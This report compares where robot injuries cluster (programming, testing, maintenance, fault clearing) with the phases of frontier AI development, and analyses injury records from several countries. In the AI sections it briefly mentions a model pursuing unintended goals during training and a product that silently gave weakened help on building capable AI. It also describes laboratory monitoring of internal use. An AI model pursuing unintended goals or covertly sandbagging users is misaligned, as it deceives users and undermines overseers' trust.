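# Robot injuries during testing, maintenance and programming, and what they imply for AI laboratories

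## Phases in the life of a robot and of an AI model

Many accidents with industrial robots happen outside normal production, while people install, program, test, adjust or repair the machine, according to the Technical Manual that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes for its inspectors. The manual's current chapter on robots, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, dates from September 2021, according to OSHA's index page *Robotics*. OSHA's *Guidelines for Robotics Safety* (1987) already made the same claim, and both documents base it on studies from Sweden and Japan. *Safety Principles for Industrial Robots* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's ILO Encyclopaedia, makes the stronger claim that the majority of incidents and accidents happen outside normal operation.

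OSHA has also called these occasions "non-routine operating conditions". Non-routine work is a convenient name for everything people do to a robot other than running it in production, including cleaning it and clearing faults.

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, also spend a long while building, testing and using a product before any customer touches it. In January 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that this period carries risks of its own. These include thieves copying a model, employees misusing it, and the model itself pursuing goals that nobody intended, possibly during training. METR compared AI laboratories with handlers of dangerous pathogens and developers of nuclear technology, and did not mention robots. But OSHA's claim suggests that the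 risks of frontier AI may even be concentrated in the developer's own work on the model, as robot accidents seem to be concentrated in work on the robot.

### The parts of a robot cell

A robot cell consists of a robot, its tools, the machines it serves and the barriers around them. The robot is a jointed arm, usually driven by electric motors, that carries a tool such as a gripper or welding torch at its wrist. A computer called the controller stores the program, reads the sensors and drives the motors. Programmers use a hand-held control called a teach pendant to move the arm step by step and record the positions it should later repeat. Pendants often include an enabling device, a three-position switch that allows the arm to move only while the worker holds it in the middle position. The arm stops if the worker lets go of the switch or clenches it in fright.

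A robot's arm can reach far beyond its base, so OSHA distinguishes several spaces around it. The maximum space is everything the moving parts could reach. The restricted space is the smaller area to which mechanical stops or other limiting devices confine them, and the operating space is the area that the current program uses. A fence normally encloses the whole area, and the space it guards is called the safeguarded space. In the classic arrangement, the gate has an interlock that stops all automatic motion when the gate is opened. To restart the robot, someone must close the gate and then press a switch outside the fence. Light curtains and pressure-sensitive mats can also stop the robot when somebody steps in.

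A cell runs in one of two modes. In automatic mode the controller runs the finished program at production speed, and nobody needs to command the individual movements. In manual mode a trained worker directs the arm from the pendant, at reduced speed. The choice of mode also decides what protects people. Automatic operation depends on keeping them out, whereas manual mode lets them in and depends on slow motion, the enabling device and the worker's own control of the machine. (Collaborative robots are an exception. They share space with workers even in automatic mode, and their safety comes from keeping track of distance, from limits on speed and force, or from a worker's hand guiding the arm.)

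### A robot from installation to repair

A robot cell begins with installation and commissioning, when workers connect the robot to its surroundings and prove that it works. An integrator, the company that combines the robot with its tools and neighbouring machines, usually leads this work. Fitters and technicians work right at the arm when the permanent guards may not all be in place, so OSHA advises temporary ones. This combination of equipment has never run before, and a wrong connection made during assembly may stay hidden until the first test. OSHA says that errors in design, assembly and installation come to light in these early stages. The integrator is supposed to have a written risk assessment before commissioning. Before the first regular start-up, the integrator also tests the cell with the site's own power supply and machinery, and the employer checks the results.

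Programming comes next, and it often brings a person inside the fence, because the programmer has to see up close whether the gripper meets the part. In the most common method, the programmer leads the arm through its task with the pendant. In another, the programmer moves the arm through the task by hand. Writing the program on a computer away from the robot avoids some of this work inside the fence, but someone generally still has to go to the robot and correct the positions. An older edition of the manual chapter, OSHA's *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, states that the safeguards used in production may be "deactivated or inoperative" during such work. Its glossary also has an entry for checking a program with a person inside the restricted space while the robot runs at its programmed speed, rather than the slower speed used for teaching.

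In production, the operator stands outside the safeguarded area, the robot runs in automatic mode, and every safeguard should be active. Under OSHA's rule for this phase, the operator should never have access to the hazards. But production lines jam. In 1987 OSHA described a new kind of employee whom robots had brought into the factory, the corrective maintenance worker, who is normally present throughout operation to adjust speeds, correct the robot's grip and free stuck parts. This worker has to go near the robot from time to time, and each visit is non-routine work even though it happens during an ordinary production shift.

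People who repair a robot go back inside the safeguarded space. Where the job allows, they first cut the robot off from its energy sources and lock the switch, a procedure called lockout/tagout. Some faults appear only when the power is on. In those cases, OSHA tells employers to put the robot in manual mode, but warns that some safeguards of automatic mode may then be inactive. The ILO Encyclopaedia notes that troubleshooting often means starting a machine that is already in a potentially hazardous condition.

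In the glossary of the older OSHA chapter, "initial start-up" covers the first time power is applied after installation, a modification, a program edit or a repair. A robot that has run for ten years therefore goes through this phase again when someone repairs it or changes a line of its program.

### A frontier model from pretraining to later updates

The life of a frontier model starts with pretraining. The developer's computers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts text well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published account of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 and their tests, lists three kinds of training material: openly available web content, datasets both public and private, and artificial data that other models produced. Engineers supervise the run, but the model does little except predict. Security around the weights is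 the most important protection at this stage because, as METR points out, they can be stolen for as long as the developer possesses them, even if training stops.

Post-training then turns a predictor of text into a model that can carry out tasks. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many tasks involve writing and running code or using other software, so the model now takes actions, within a test environment that should be cut off from real systems. The developer also trains it to refuse harmful requests. Microsoft AI (2026) built safety training into the reinforcement learning of its model MAI-Thinking-1 and, throughout development, had people try to make the model fail, a practice called red-teaming. Developers have shifted effort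 towards post-training, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international scientific assessment, describes capability improvements as coming increasingly from this stage.

Safety testing examines what the model can do and what it tends to do. Developers test snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at various points in training, and some are deliberately unprotected. Anthropic also produces a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, so that testers can measure dangerous abilities without refusals interfering. Outside evaluators may receive a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both. When the tested version does not refuse, protection has to come from the limits of the test environment, control over who has access, and the people watching.

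In internal use, the developer's own staff work with the model, often giving it access to the company's computers. This can begin well before release. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available inside the company on 24 February 2026. In April it published the system card and gave access to only a small number of outside partners. Before the internal launch, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, its first such review, to check that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. It also monitored what Mythos 5.1 did in internal use. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's engineers also used the latest versions before the public could, and completed software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

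When a model is released to the public, the developer adds a further layer of protection for outside use. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, but Anthropic offers Fable to everyone with strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos to vetted organisations with looser ones. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the service handed certain high-risk requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. These protections are part of the service around the model. A developer that releases weights for download cannot count on them, because whoever runs a copy controls the service around it.

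An AI product can change after release. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weakened help, without telling users, when they asked about building highly capable AI, and that Anthropic has since modified that limit. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also adjusted the safeguards to block fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5 had at launch. Version 5.2 followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the new system card, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the card's account of training and those in earlier cards.

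In practice, these phases can overlap and repeat. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen worked out from OpenAI's documents that red-teaming of GPT-4o, on snapshots from different stages of training, ran from early March to late June 2024. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, so testing continued for more than a month after the launch. Company safety policies allow for such overlaps. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives examples of evaluations they schedule during training, before deployment and after it. Developers also continue to use a model internally after its public release, for as long as they find it useful. A developer can also repeat the later phases without repeating the first. SemiAnalysis' industry analysis *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained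 base as GPT-4o.

### The argument from robots to AI laboratories

With both life cycles in view, the reasoning from one to the other takes this form:

1. Serious robot harm clusters in non-routine work.
2. Identifiable conditions of that work cause the clustering.
3. AI laboratories share those conditions during training, testing and internal use.
4. No difference between the two cases cancels the inference.

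*Conclusion:* AI laboratories need their strongest safeguards before release.

The first premise has to be checked against injury records, and "clusters" could mean two things. Non-routine work may account for a large share of all injuries, or it may have a high injury rate per hour worked, and either can be true without the other.

The second premise connects factories to computers. If robots injure programmers and repairers simply because these people stand within reach of a heavy moving arm, the accident figures have little bearing on software. But if the cause is switched-off protections, equipment that nobody has yet seen run, or pressure to restart production, similar conditions could in principle occur in a laboratory. The third premise, which concerns whether they do, could hold for one phase and fail for another, since a model in pretraining and a model at work on company servers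 are in very different positions.

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish because it denies that any relevant difference exists, so an objector needs to find only one. An obvious candidate is reach. In any phase of its life, a robot can hurt the few people near it, while public release multiplies the number of people who can use a model or be harmed by its use.

The conclusion also goes further than METR did. METR asked laboratories to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, guard the weights and monitor their own use of models, but it still called testing before public release probably necessary. Someone could agree with all of that and think that the strongest safeguards belong at release. Deciding where the strongest safeguards belong requires comparing the harm that arises inside laboratories with the harm outside them, and assuming that protection should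 be heaviest where the expected harm is greatest.

OSHA's claim classifies work by kind rather than by date, so a repair in a robot's tenth year still counts as non-routine. If "before release" means only the months before launch, the conclusion omits the retraining, testing and internal use that continue afterwards. The closer parallel to non-routine work is everything a developer does to or with a model inside the company, before or after launch.

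## What the records of robot injuries show

More than a dozen sets of records can be used to check the premise that serious harm from robots clusters in non-routine work. The oldest is a Swedish questionnaire from the 1970s, and the largest is a collection of Ohio compensation claims through 2020. They show what share of injuries happened in each kind of work, but almost none show the injury rate, because hardly any of the researchers knew how many hours people spent on each.

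Robot accidents have also been hard to find in the records. Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues (1982), in *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA*, complained that Japanese accident reports had no entry for robots, so many cases were probably counted among injuries from other powered machines. (FTA is fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its possible causes.) Järvinen, Karwowski and colleagues, in *Industrial robot-related accidents in Finland*, made the same complaint and warned that many accidents might never be recorded. When Layne (2023) counted American deaths in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, the official codes for sources of injury still had no category for robots alone. Layne had to search the written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless", a method that misses cases described in other terms.

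### The early surveys in Sweden and Japan

In the earliest Swedish study, published in 1979, Carlsson, Harms-Ringdahl and Kjellén surveyed a steelworkers' union by questionnaire and found 15 injuries between January 1976 and June 1978. The union's members worked with about 270 robots. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987), a review and factory study for the US government, reports that a common cause was pressing the wrong control. According to Kawaguchi and colleagues, the Swedish researchers described typical patterns rather than individual accidents. Some workers had casually walked up to a robot in automatic operation. Others had pressed a wrong button in manual operation, been bruised when a robot malfunctioned, or cut themselves on a tool at the robot's wrist. The list mixes production with non-routine work and gives no counts, so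 it can't be used to calculate the share of injuries that happened during non-routine work.

The Japanese evidence does have counts. Japan's industrial robot association ran its own accident questionnaire, and Kawaguchi and colleagues tabulated the causes of 18 near accidents from it. Their percentages translate into small whole numbers:

- Four cases belong to normal running. The robot malfunctioned in one and neighbouring equipment in another, and in two a person carelessly approached the robot.
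- Twelve belong to non-routine work. Six were malfunctions of the robot or its neighbours during teaching and test runs, three were malfunctions in manual operation, and three came during inspection, adjustment or repair.
- Two fall under "other".

Non-routine work therefore has two thirds of the cases. (The running text attaches this figure to "automatic operation", evidently a slip, since the table assigns the cases to teaching, testing, manual operation and repair.)

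But nobody was hurt in these near accidents. The same survey found four actual injuries, and three of them happened during normal operation: a finger caught between a part and its fixture, a cut from a steel sheet the robot was carrying, and a blow from the swinging arm. Only the fourth, a head wound, happened during adjustment. Four cases are too few to prove much, but near accidents could plausibly overstate the share of non-routine work, because a programmer who moves the arm slowly and watches it closely is well placed to notice a wrong movement, get out of the way and report it afterwards.

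Kawaguchi and colleagues wrote that manual operation accounted for most of the danger, but that robots were also much more dangerous than other automatic machines during routine automatic work. They considered the 22% figure for normal running rather high for a machine that is supposed to work by itself. In 1983 Sugimoto and Kawaguchi summarised their findings and the Swedish ones in English. Helander and Karwan quote the result, which describes near accidents as accidents: "A majority of accidents occur during teaching, testing, and maintenance."

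Something similar may have happened in Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986). *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* mentions 18 Japanese robot accidents that resulted in injury, with unauthorised entry into the robot's reach as an important factor, and cites a 1977 paper by Sugimoto. These may be different events, though the number is suspicious. The early surveys support OSHA's wording that "many" accidents happen outside normal operation, but they do not establish that most injuries do.

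### Two readings of 36 Swedish accidents

A later Swedish study seems more reliable. In 1984 Carlsson, writing for the National Board of Occupational Safety and Health, analysed 36 accidents that had injured workers. Two American reviews report the results but give different accounts of what the workers were doing at the time.

Sanderson and colleagues report that 14 of 36 accidents happened during normal operation of the robot and 15 (42%) during repair, programming or set-up. The other seven are unassigned. Helander and Karwan also report a group of 14, presumably the same one, but say these accidents happened while the operator was adjusting the flow of material to the robot. They assume that the operator was probably within the robot's reach in most of these cases. They count 13 accidents during programming, maintenance and start-up, and find that the study "partially" supports the view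 that programming and maintenance are the most hazardous tasks.

Both descriptions of the 14 can be true, because "normal operation" refers to the robot's state and "adjusting the flow of material" refers to the person's task. OSHA's 1987 guidelines would have assigned this task to the corrective maintenance worker. If it counts as non-routine work, the non-routine share rises from about 40% to at least 75%.

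It is not obvious where to draw this line. Kawaguchi and colleagues classify dressing the tip of a welding robot as a job that accompanies automatic operation, because it happens so often, even though the robot stops for it. At the computer-cabinet factory that Helander and Karwan visited, operators cleaned the welding tip about 30 times a day, close to the arm. Work done that often is routine in the ordinary sense, but for safety it seems more important that the person doing it stands where the fence is meant to keep people out.

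If the broad definition takes "normal operation" to mean that the robot runs undisturbed and everybody stays outside the fence, then normal operation can hardly injure anyone unless a part flies out of the cell or the fence fails. Almost every injury from a well-fenced robot will therefore fall outside normal operation. A high share of such injuries confirms that fences work and that people sometimes have to go behind them, but it does not show that programming or testing is dangerous for some further reason.

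The 1984 study has another weakness as evidence about robots. Helander and Karwan report that 28 of the 36 accidents involved "manual manipulators", used mainly to move material, and warn that the results may therefore have limited applicability to robots. The Japanese industrial standard of the time classed manual manipulators, which a person operates, as industrial robots. Kawaguchi and colleagues excluded machines that move only while someone operates them, because these do not start unexpectedly. Sanderson and colleagues, however, describe the 28 machines simply as robots that manipulated parts. If Helander and Karwan are right, only eight of the accidents may have involved robots that run a program by themselves. Neither review reports what the workers in those eight cases were doing.

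### Deaths

The first deaths to reach the research literature are also hard to classify. Sanderson and colleagues collected four from Japan: a repairman who climbed the fence of a working robot, a worker who crossed a conveyor to remove a defective part, one who restarted a robot before getting clear of it, and one who was still in the cell when a colleague started a welding robot. They added an American die-cast operator who died in 1984 after entering a cell in automatic operation, perhaps to clean up scrap metal. They concluded that all five had gone in to fix something they saw as a problem. A researcher would therefore class most of these deaths under production if coding by the robot's mode, but as non-routine if coding by the worker's purpose.

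OSHA illustrates its claim with four accidents, two of which happened in automatic mode. One of those two appears, from the details, to be the death of the die-cast operator. In the other, a service worker cleaned a sensor, and the sensor then signalled the robot to resume its program.

Larger collections came from OSHA's online database of accident investigations. *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* (Anandan, 2015), an article for a robotics trade association, reports a search that returned 37 robot accidents from 1984 to 2013, 27 of them fatal. A later search by Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, reported in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), returned 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal. Deaths make up two thirds or more of these cases, so the searches evidently miss nearly all ordinary injuries. They also miss some deaths, because Layne found 41 in a slightly shorter period.

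Layne's study is the best available record of fatal robot accidents. It draws on the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news reports and government files, usually with at least two documents for each death. Layne searched the census by keyword, then read the description of each match to confirm that a robot was involved. The study identified 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017, of which 34 involved stationary robots and seven involved mobile ones. In 32 cases, according to the descriptions, the robot hit or crushed the worker while moving under its own power.

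Planned or urgent maintenance appears in 24 of the 41 descriptions (59%). Seventeen of the 24 specify the kind of maintenance, and in 12 of those the worker was trying to get an interrupted process going again by freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Layne had no separate category for programming, testing or installation, so the study doesn't show how many people died during those activities.

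Maintenance accounted for 24 of the 41 deaths, but a sample this small leaves its true share uncertain. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion from a small sample, runs from 43% to 72%. If the deaths are treated as draws from a process in which maintenance's share stays the same, that share could be somewhat below half.

Incomplete descriptions probably affect the maintenance share more than chance does, and they lower it. Maintenance appears in the descriptions of 8 of the 19 deaths from 1992 to 2004 and 16 of the 22 from 2005 to 2017. Fuller descriptions could account for this entire rise. Descriptions grew longer, especially after the Bureau expanded the space for them in 2011, and mentions of the type of robot also doubled, from 10 cases to 20, even though every robot has a type. Layne therefore treats the maintenance figures as lower bounds. In the later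 period, when deaths were better described, the share was 73%, with an interval from 52% to 87%.

The official event codes alone would put the share of deaths during maintenance at 27%, less than half of what the descriptions show. Only 11 of the 41 deaths carry the code for getting caught in running machinery during maintenance or cleaning. Another 14 carry the code for getting caught in running machinery in cases not classified elsewhere. The remaining 16 have codes for other kinds of event, such as transport incidents or blows from an object, which do not show whether the worker was doing maintenance.

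The premise is probably true for deaths. More than half of recent American robot deaths seem to have occurred during maintenance in Layne's sense, which includes clearing faults, and the share may be close to three quarters. But this evidence is about people who went in to fix something during established production, so it gives little support to the part of the official claim about programming and testing.

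### Severe injuries

*Safety of interactive robotics* (Malm, Viitaniemi and colleagues, 2010) reports a search of Finnish databases that identified 25 severe accidents attributable to robots. According to the summary that Winfield and colleagues quote, the accidents date from 1989 to 2006, mostly from the later years, and three were fatal. Many involved troubleshooting disturbances, and only about 20%, or roughly five accidents, occurred during "undisturbed automated runs". The 95% interval for the remaining 80% begins at about 61%, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain why they are the majority. However, an accident in which someone reached in to clear a jam counts as disturbed even if the robot was in the middle of a production shift. Malm and colleagues also note that Finnish robots typically operate close to people, so the figures may not apply to factories with more complete fencing.

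Many more cases come from South Korea. In *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, Lee, Shin and Lim (2021) used government statistics and investigation reports to compile 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019. By their count, 43% happened during maintenance, 11% during installation or preparation, and 46% while the robot was in operation. Non-routine work therefore accounts for at least 54% of the accidents.

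Lee and colleagues add that the accidents in operation involved "abnormal jobs", such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot, checking whether products are in good order, and a robot moving suddenly while someone takes emergency measures. The label "abnormal" seems too sweeping, since checking products is an ordinary part of production in many factories, so some of these accidents may have occurred in undisturbed production. They do not report how many cases fit each example.

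The Korean figures also contain inconsistencies. Lee and colleagues put the lowest annual total in 2007, which is outside the period they studied. They cite an earlier investigation of 273 accidents from 2011 to 2015 as agreeing with theirs, but five years at their maximum of 49 accidents a year would total only 245, so the two investigations must have counted differently. These problems don't necessarily bias the split between phases, but the percentages are probably less exact than you would expect from a sample of 369.

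Japanese records show a similar pattern. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012), in *Proposal of Revision of Regulations Based on Labour Accident Analysis and Questionnaire*, analysed accidents at work and found that the most common cause was people entering the robot's working area for maintenance and inspection, though this may not account for most of the accidents.

The counts for each phase depend heavily on how researchers classify a person who steps into a running process. In the table, the narrow count covers only programming, installation, testing and repair. The broad count also includes people who intervened in production, for example to clear a fault or correct the flow of parts.

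| Records | Cases | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese near accidents (Kawaguchi and colleagues) | 18 | 12 (67%) | up to 14 (78%) |
| Swedish accidents of the 1984 study (Sanderson and colleagues; Helander and Karwan) | 36 | 13 to 15 (36–42%) | 27 to 29 (75–81%) |
| US deaths (Layne) | 41 | 12 (29%) | 24 (59%) |
| Finnish severe accidents (Malm and colleagues) | 25 | – | about 20 (80%) |
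| South Korean accidents (Lee and colleagues) | 369 | 54% | up to 100% |

The narrow count of US deaths excludes the 12 workers who were freeing jams, cleaning sensors or troubleshooting, but includes seven cases in which the description does not specify the kind of maintenance. The South Korean maintenance category may also include some clearing of faults. Non-routine work accounts for a majority of cases in every set of records on the broad count, but only in South Korea and among the Japanese near accidents on the narrow count.

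Since 2015, United States employers under federal OSHA have had to report every severe work injury, meaning one that leads to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in these reports up to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, with 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, with 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues looked for patterns in the workers' tasks and in how the injuries happened, but called for more structured and detailed descriptions in the reports. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, note that this study did not examine the robots' operating conditions in detail. Without that information,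 nobody can tell how many of the 77 accidents happened during production and how many during non-routine work.

Some other collections do not show the phase of work in which accidents happened. Sanderson and colleagues mention an American carmaker with 16 non-fatal robot accidents in about 24 years, but do not give the phases. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* sorts 303 accident reports into seven types by mechanism, and the largest, "unexpected activation", accounts for more than 60%. This fits the idea that people get hurt when they approach a robot that has stopped and might start again. But the mechanism does not identify the phase, because an unexpected start can injure a programmer, a repairer or an operator loading parts.

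Judging by the Finnish and Korean records, most severe injuries probably happen outside undisturbed production. It is much less certain that most happen during programming, testing, installation and planned repair, and the only substantial evidence for this is the Korean figure of 54%.

### Minor injuries

The Ohio claims are the largest of these collections and the only one made up mainly of minor injuries. Ohio's state insurance system for injured workers covers about two thirds of the state's workforce. Suresh and colleagues searched its claims from 2001 to 2020 for a long list of keywords and found 2,399 candidates. Three reviewers then read each description and rated how likely it was that a robot was involved, which left 1,076 claims. In 85% of these, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than seven days of work, and one claim was for a death.

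The researchers coded the type of event, the worker's occupation, the type of robot, and whether the robot was caged and powered. They did not code whether the worker was running, programming or repairing it, and the descriptions, which were one to three sentences long, might not have had enough detail for that. In 55% of claims, the description was too short to determine whether the robot was caged, and in 33% it was too short to determine whether the robot had power.

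The other codes give only indirect evidence of what the worker was doing. In 202 claims, or 19%, the robot had no power, so it cannot have been running a production program at the time. Another 522 claims involved a powered robot, but robots usually have power during programming and some troubleshooting too. Industrial machinery mechanics, who do much of the repair work, filed 56 claims, compared with 123 from welders and related trades and 108 from labourers and material movers. But an operator can also clear a jam, so occupation is a poor guide to the task.

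Many of the injuries also differed in kind from those in the fatality records. About 58% came from contact with objects or equipment, 21% from overexertion and similar bodily strain, and 11% from falls, slips and trips. The strain category includes injuries from loading and unloading parts during routine work with a robot. The study counts these as robot-related, but no fence or interlock would have prevented them.

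The collection also leaves out most very large employers in Ohio, because they insure themselves, and injured workers who never file a claim. Suresh and colleagues did not have reliable employee numbers for all the firms, so they could not calculate rates. Three quarters of the claims are labeled "collaborative", but the study used that label for applications such as welding and material handling, which conventional robots also perform. The figure is therefore not a count of injuries from the newer robots that share space with people.

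The share of minor injuries that happen during non-routine work is therefore unknown, and it may well be lower than the share of deaths. Strains and other injuries from handling parts can happen on any ordinary shift, without anyone entering an area that is supposed to be fenced off. The three Japanese injuries during normal operation (a trapped finger, a cut and a bruise) seem to have been of this kind.

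## A large share of injuries and a high rate of injury

A kind of work can produce many injuries because it is dangerous or because people do a great deal of it. Telling the two apart requires a measure of exposure, meaning how much of the work people did. Exposure can be counted in hours, in entries into the safeguarded space, or in robot-years, where one robot in service for one year counts as one. The rate of harm is the number of injuries per unit of exposure. If phase $i$ has exposure $E_i$ and rate $r_i$, its share of all injuries is its exposure times its rate, divided by the sum of that product over all phases:

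$$\text{share}_i = \frac{E_i \, r_i}{\sum_j E_j \, r_j}$$

The claim that injuries concentrate in non-routine work therefore has two exact meanings. As a claim about share, it means that non-routine work accounts for more than half of all injuries. As a claim about rate, it means that an hour of non-routine work causes more injuries than an hour of production. This is true exactly when non-routine work has a larger share of the injuries than of the hours. If it took up a tenth of the hours and caused a third of the injuries, its rate would be 4.5 times that of production, even though two thirds of the injuries happened in production. (Counts of AI incidents have the same ambiguity, because many more people use a model after its public release than before.)

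Injuries also differ in severity, so the phase with the most injuries may not do the most harm. In this table of invented figures, each phase leads on a different measure:

| Phase | Hours of work | Injuries | Injuries per 1,000 hours | Average days lost per injury | Total days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 120,000 | 60 | 0.5 | 3 | 180 |
| Programming | 4,000 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
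| Repair | 10,000 | 20 | 2 | 36 | 720 |

Production has the largest share of injuries, programming has the highest injury rate, and repair has the worst injuries and 72% of the lost days. Real machinery accidents also tend to be severe. The ILO's *Moving parts of machines* cites British statistics in which contact with moving machinery or the material in it accounted for 5% of all accidents at work but 10% of fatal and major ones.

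### Visits to one welding cell

Helander and Karwan visited a computer-cabinet factory with three welding robots and two operators, and recorded how often workers performed each task. Eight of the tasks brought someone close to the arm. Of these, Helander and Karwan considered cleaning the welding tip and reprogramming the welding points potentially the most dangerous.

Over 250 working days a year, workers clean the tip 7,500 times (30 times a day) and reprogram the robot about 50 times (once a week). The other six tasks, such as starting the robot each morning and replacing the welding wire, add roughly 400 visits to the arm, so tip cleaning accounts for about 94% of all visits. The factory had no reported accidents and one close call, when a power disruption made the arm drop suddenly during programming. Since programming makes up less than 1% of visits, the close call hints at a high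 risk per programming visit, though a single event can't establish a rate.

Suppose 100 cells like this one had ten accidents in a year, five during tip cleaning and five during reprogramming. Each task would account for half the accidents, but the rates would be one per 150,000 cleanings and one per 1,000 reprogrammings. Entering the cell to reprogram the robot would therefore be 150 times as risky as entering to clean the tips.

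Most of that difference could disappear if exposure were measured in hours. If each cleaning took a minute and each reprogramming two hours, a cell would have 125 hours of cleaning a year and 100 hours of reprogramming, so the risk per hour would differ by only a quarter. These durations are also assumptions, but reprogramming could take several hours, or days for a major change, at one of the six factories in Jones's *A Study of Safety and Production Problems and Safety Strategies* (1986), a doctoral thesis on industrial robots. Entries are the better unit if the danger comes from walking up to a stopped robot that might restart, while hours are better if it comes from working beside an arm with its power on.

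### Tip cleaning as production or maintenance

The result also depends on whether tip cleaning counts as production or servicing. OSHA's lockout rule defines normal production as using a machine for its intended function. Servicing and maintenance include cleaning and unjamming wherever an unexpected start could endanger the worker. Tip cleaning seems to be servicing under these definitions, but the rule exempts some minor servicing during production. In a letter to the manufacturer Navistar, OSHA (1991) wrote that nearly every task on a machine is essential to production, so being essential does not by itself qualify a task for the exemption. The task must also be routine, repetitive and integral to production, and the worker must have effective protection.

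Tip cleaning is routine and repetitive, and the robot can't keep welding without it. But the cell had no safety gates, floor mats or lockout procedures, and the operator could not reach the emergency stop while cleaning, so the exception for minor servicing would probably not apply. The same task in a better-guarded cell might qualify. Freeing a jammed robot that has shut down is a clearer case, and OSHA's *Case Study 2* classes it as neither normal production nor minor servicing. The exception is a sensible way to decide who must lock out a machine, but a poor way to sort injuries, because poor guarding would move a task from production to servicing.

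Accident researchers have had similar trouble. Jones reproduces a Japanese Ministry of Labour table of 11 robot accidents, eight of them listed as "during operation". In two of those eight, according to the Ministry's descriptions, someone was repairing or servicing the robot. Jones also reproduces Carlsson's table of the 36 Swedish accidents, which explains why the two American reviews disagreed. Carlsson labelled the disputed group of 14 "adjustment in the course of operation", which fits both readings. Repair and programming accounted for 15 accidents, but only 13 involved contact with moving equipment or material, which is probably why one review has 15 and the other 13.

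In the hypothetical example with ten accidents, the classification of tip cleaning changes both results:

| | Non-routine share of accidents | Accidents per non-routine entry |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning counts as production | 50% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cleaning counts as non-routine work | 100% | 1 in 75,500 |

The broader definition doubles the share of injuries and cuts the injury rate per entry by a factor of about 75. Pairing a large share from a broad definition with a high rate from a narrow one would therefore be a mistake, because the two figures don't describe the same work.

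### Rates per robot and per hour

The Swedish union survey recorded 15 accidents among about 270 robots over two and a half years, or one per 45 robot-years. Helander and Karwan compare this with one accident per 50 machine-years for industrial presses, previously the most hazardous machines in industry. The survey suggests that robots were about as dangerous as presses. Their accident rate was about 11% higher, but 15 accidents are too few to establish such a small difference. A 95% Poisson interval, which allows for chance variation in a count, runs from one accident per 27 robot-years to one per 80.

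Jones gives a slightly higher rate from the same survey, 2.5 accidents a year for every 100 robots, or one per 40. Sanderson and colleagues also give one per 40, for 1977. The difference probably comes from the period chosen. The union branches reported seven accidents in 1976, seven in 1977 and only one in the first half of 1978. Seven accidents a year among 270 robots is about one per 39. Both calculations may understate the rate if the factories had fewer robots in the earlier years.

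Later figures are lower. Jones reports that a Swedish study of 1979 to 1981 found one accident per 100 robots a year, though its researchers admitted that missing data made this a substantial underestimate. *Improvements in robot application safety*, a blog post by the robot manufacturer Universal Robots, gives the German rate for 2020 as 0.00043 accidents per robot, or about one per 2,300 robot-years, counting only accidents that led to at least three days' absence. Differences in what counts as an accident or a robot may explain some of the fiftyfold gap between this and the Swedish survey, but probably not all of it.

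None of these rates compares one phase with another. The Swedish survey did not record how many people worked with the robots, so nobody could calculate its accident rate per period of work. A rate per robot can also fall because people visit each robot less often, even if each visit is as dangerous as before. In an ILO example from other machinery, manual cutters caused 5.1 accidents with more than minor injuries per thousand machines, and powered cutters caused 8.6. These figures do not show whether powered cutters are more dangerous per hour of use or people use them more.

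Jones collected some of the missing data on exposure. Workers at four of the factories logged every interruption to production on seven robot systems, with 70 robots in total, mostly in 1983. They recorded 5,602 interruptions in 5,844.5 hours of production, or about one an hour, and the stoppages took up 20.8% of the time. Per robot, a spot-welding system had one interruption every three hours of production, while two systems for routing and drilling panels had one every 96 hours. A robot-year on the spot-welding system would therefore have given people more than 30 times as many occasions to approach the equipment as one on the panel systems.

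Jones found that the vast majority of close contact between workers and machinery followed an interruption, so the time lost to interruptions gives a very rough way to turn shares into rates. In the Finnish records of severe accidents, only about 20% happened during undisturbed automatic runs. If the Finnish robots ran undisturbed for 79% of the time, as Jones's systems did, then the accident rate per hour was about 15 times as high during the rest of the time. The same calculation with the South Korean figure of 54% for maintenance, installation and preparation gives a rate about 4.5 times as high as in operation.

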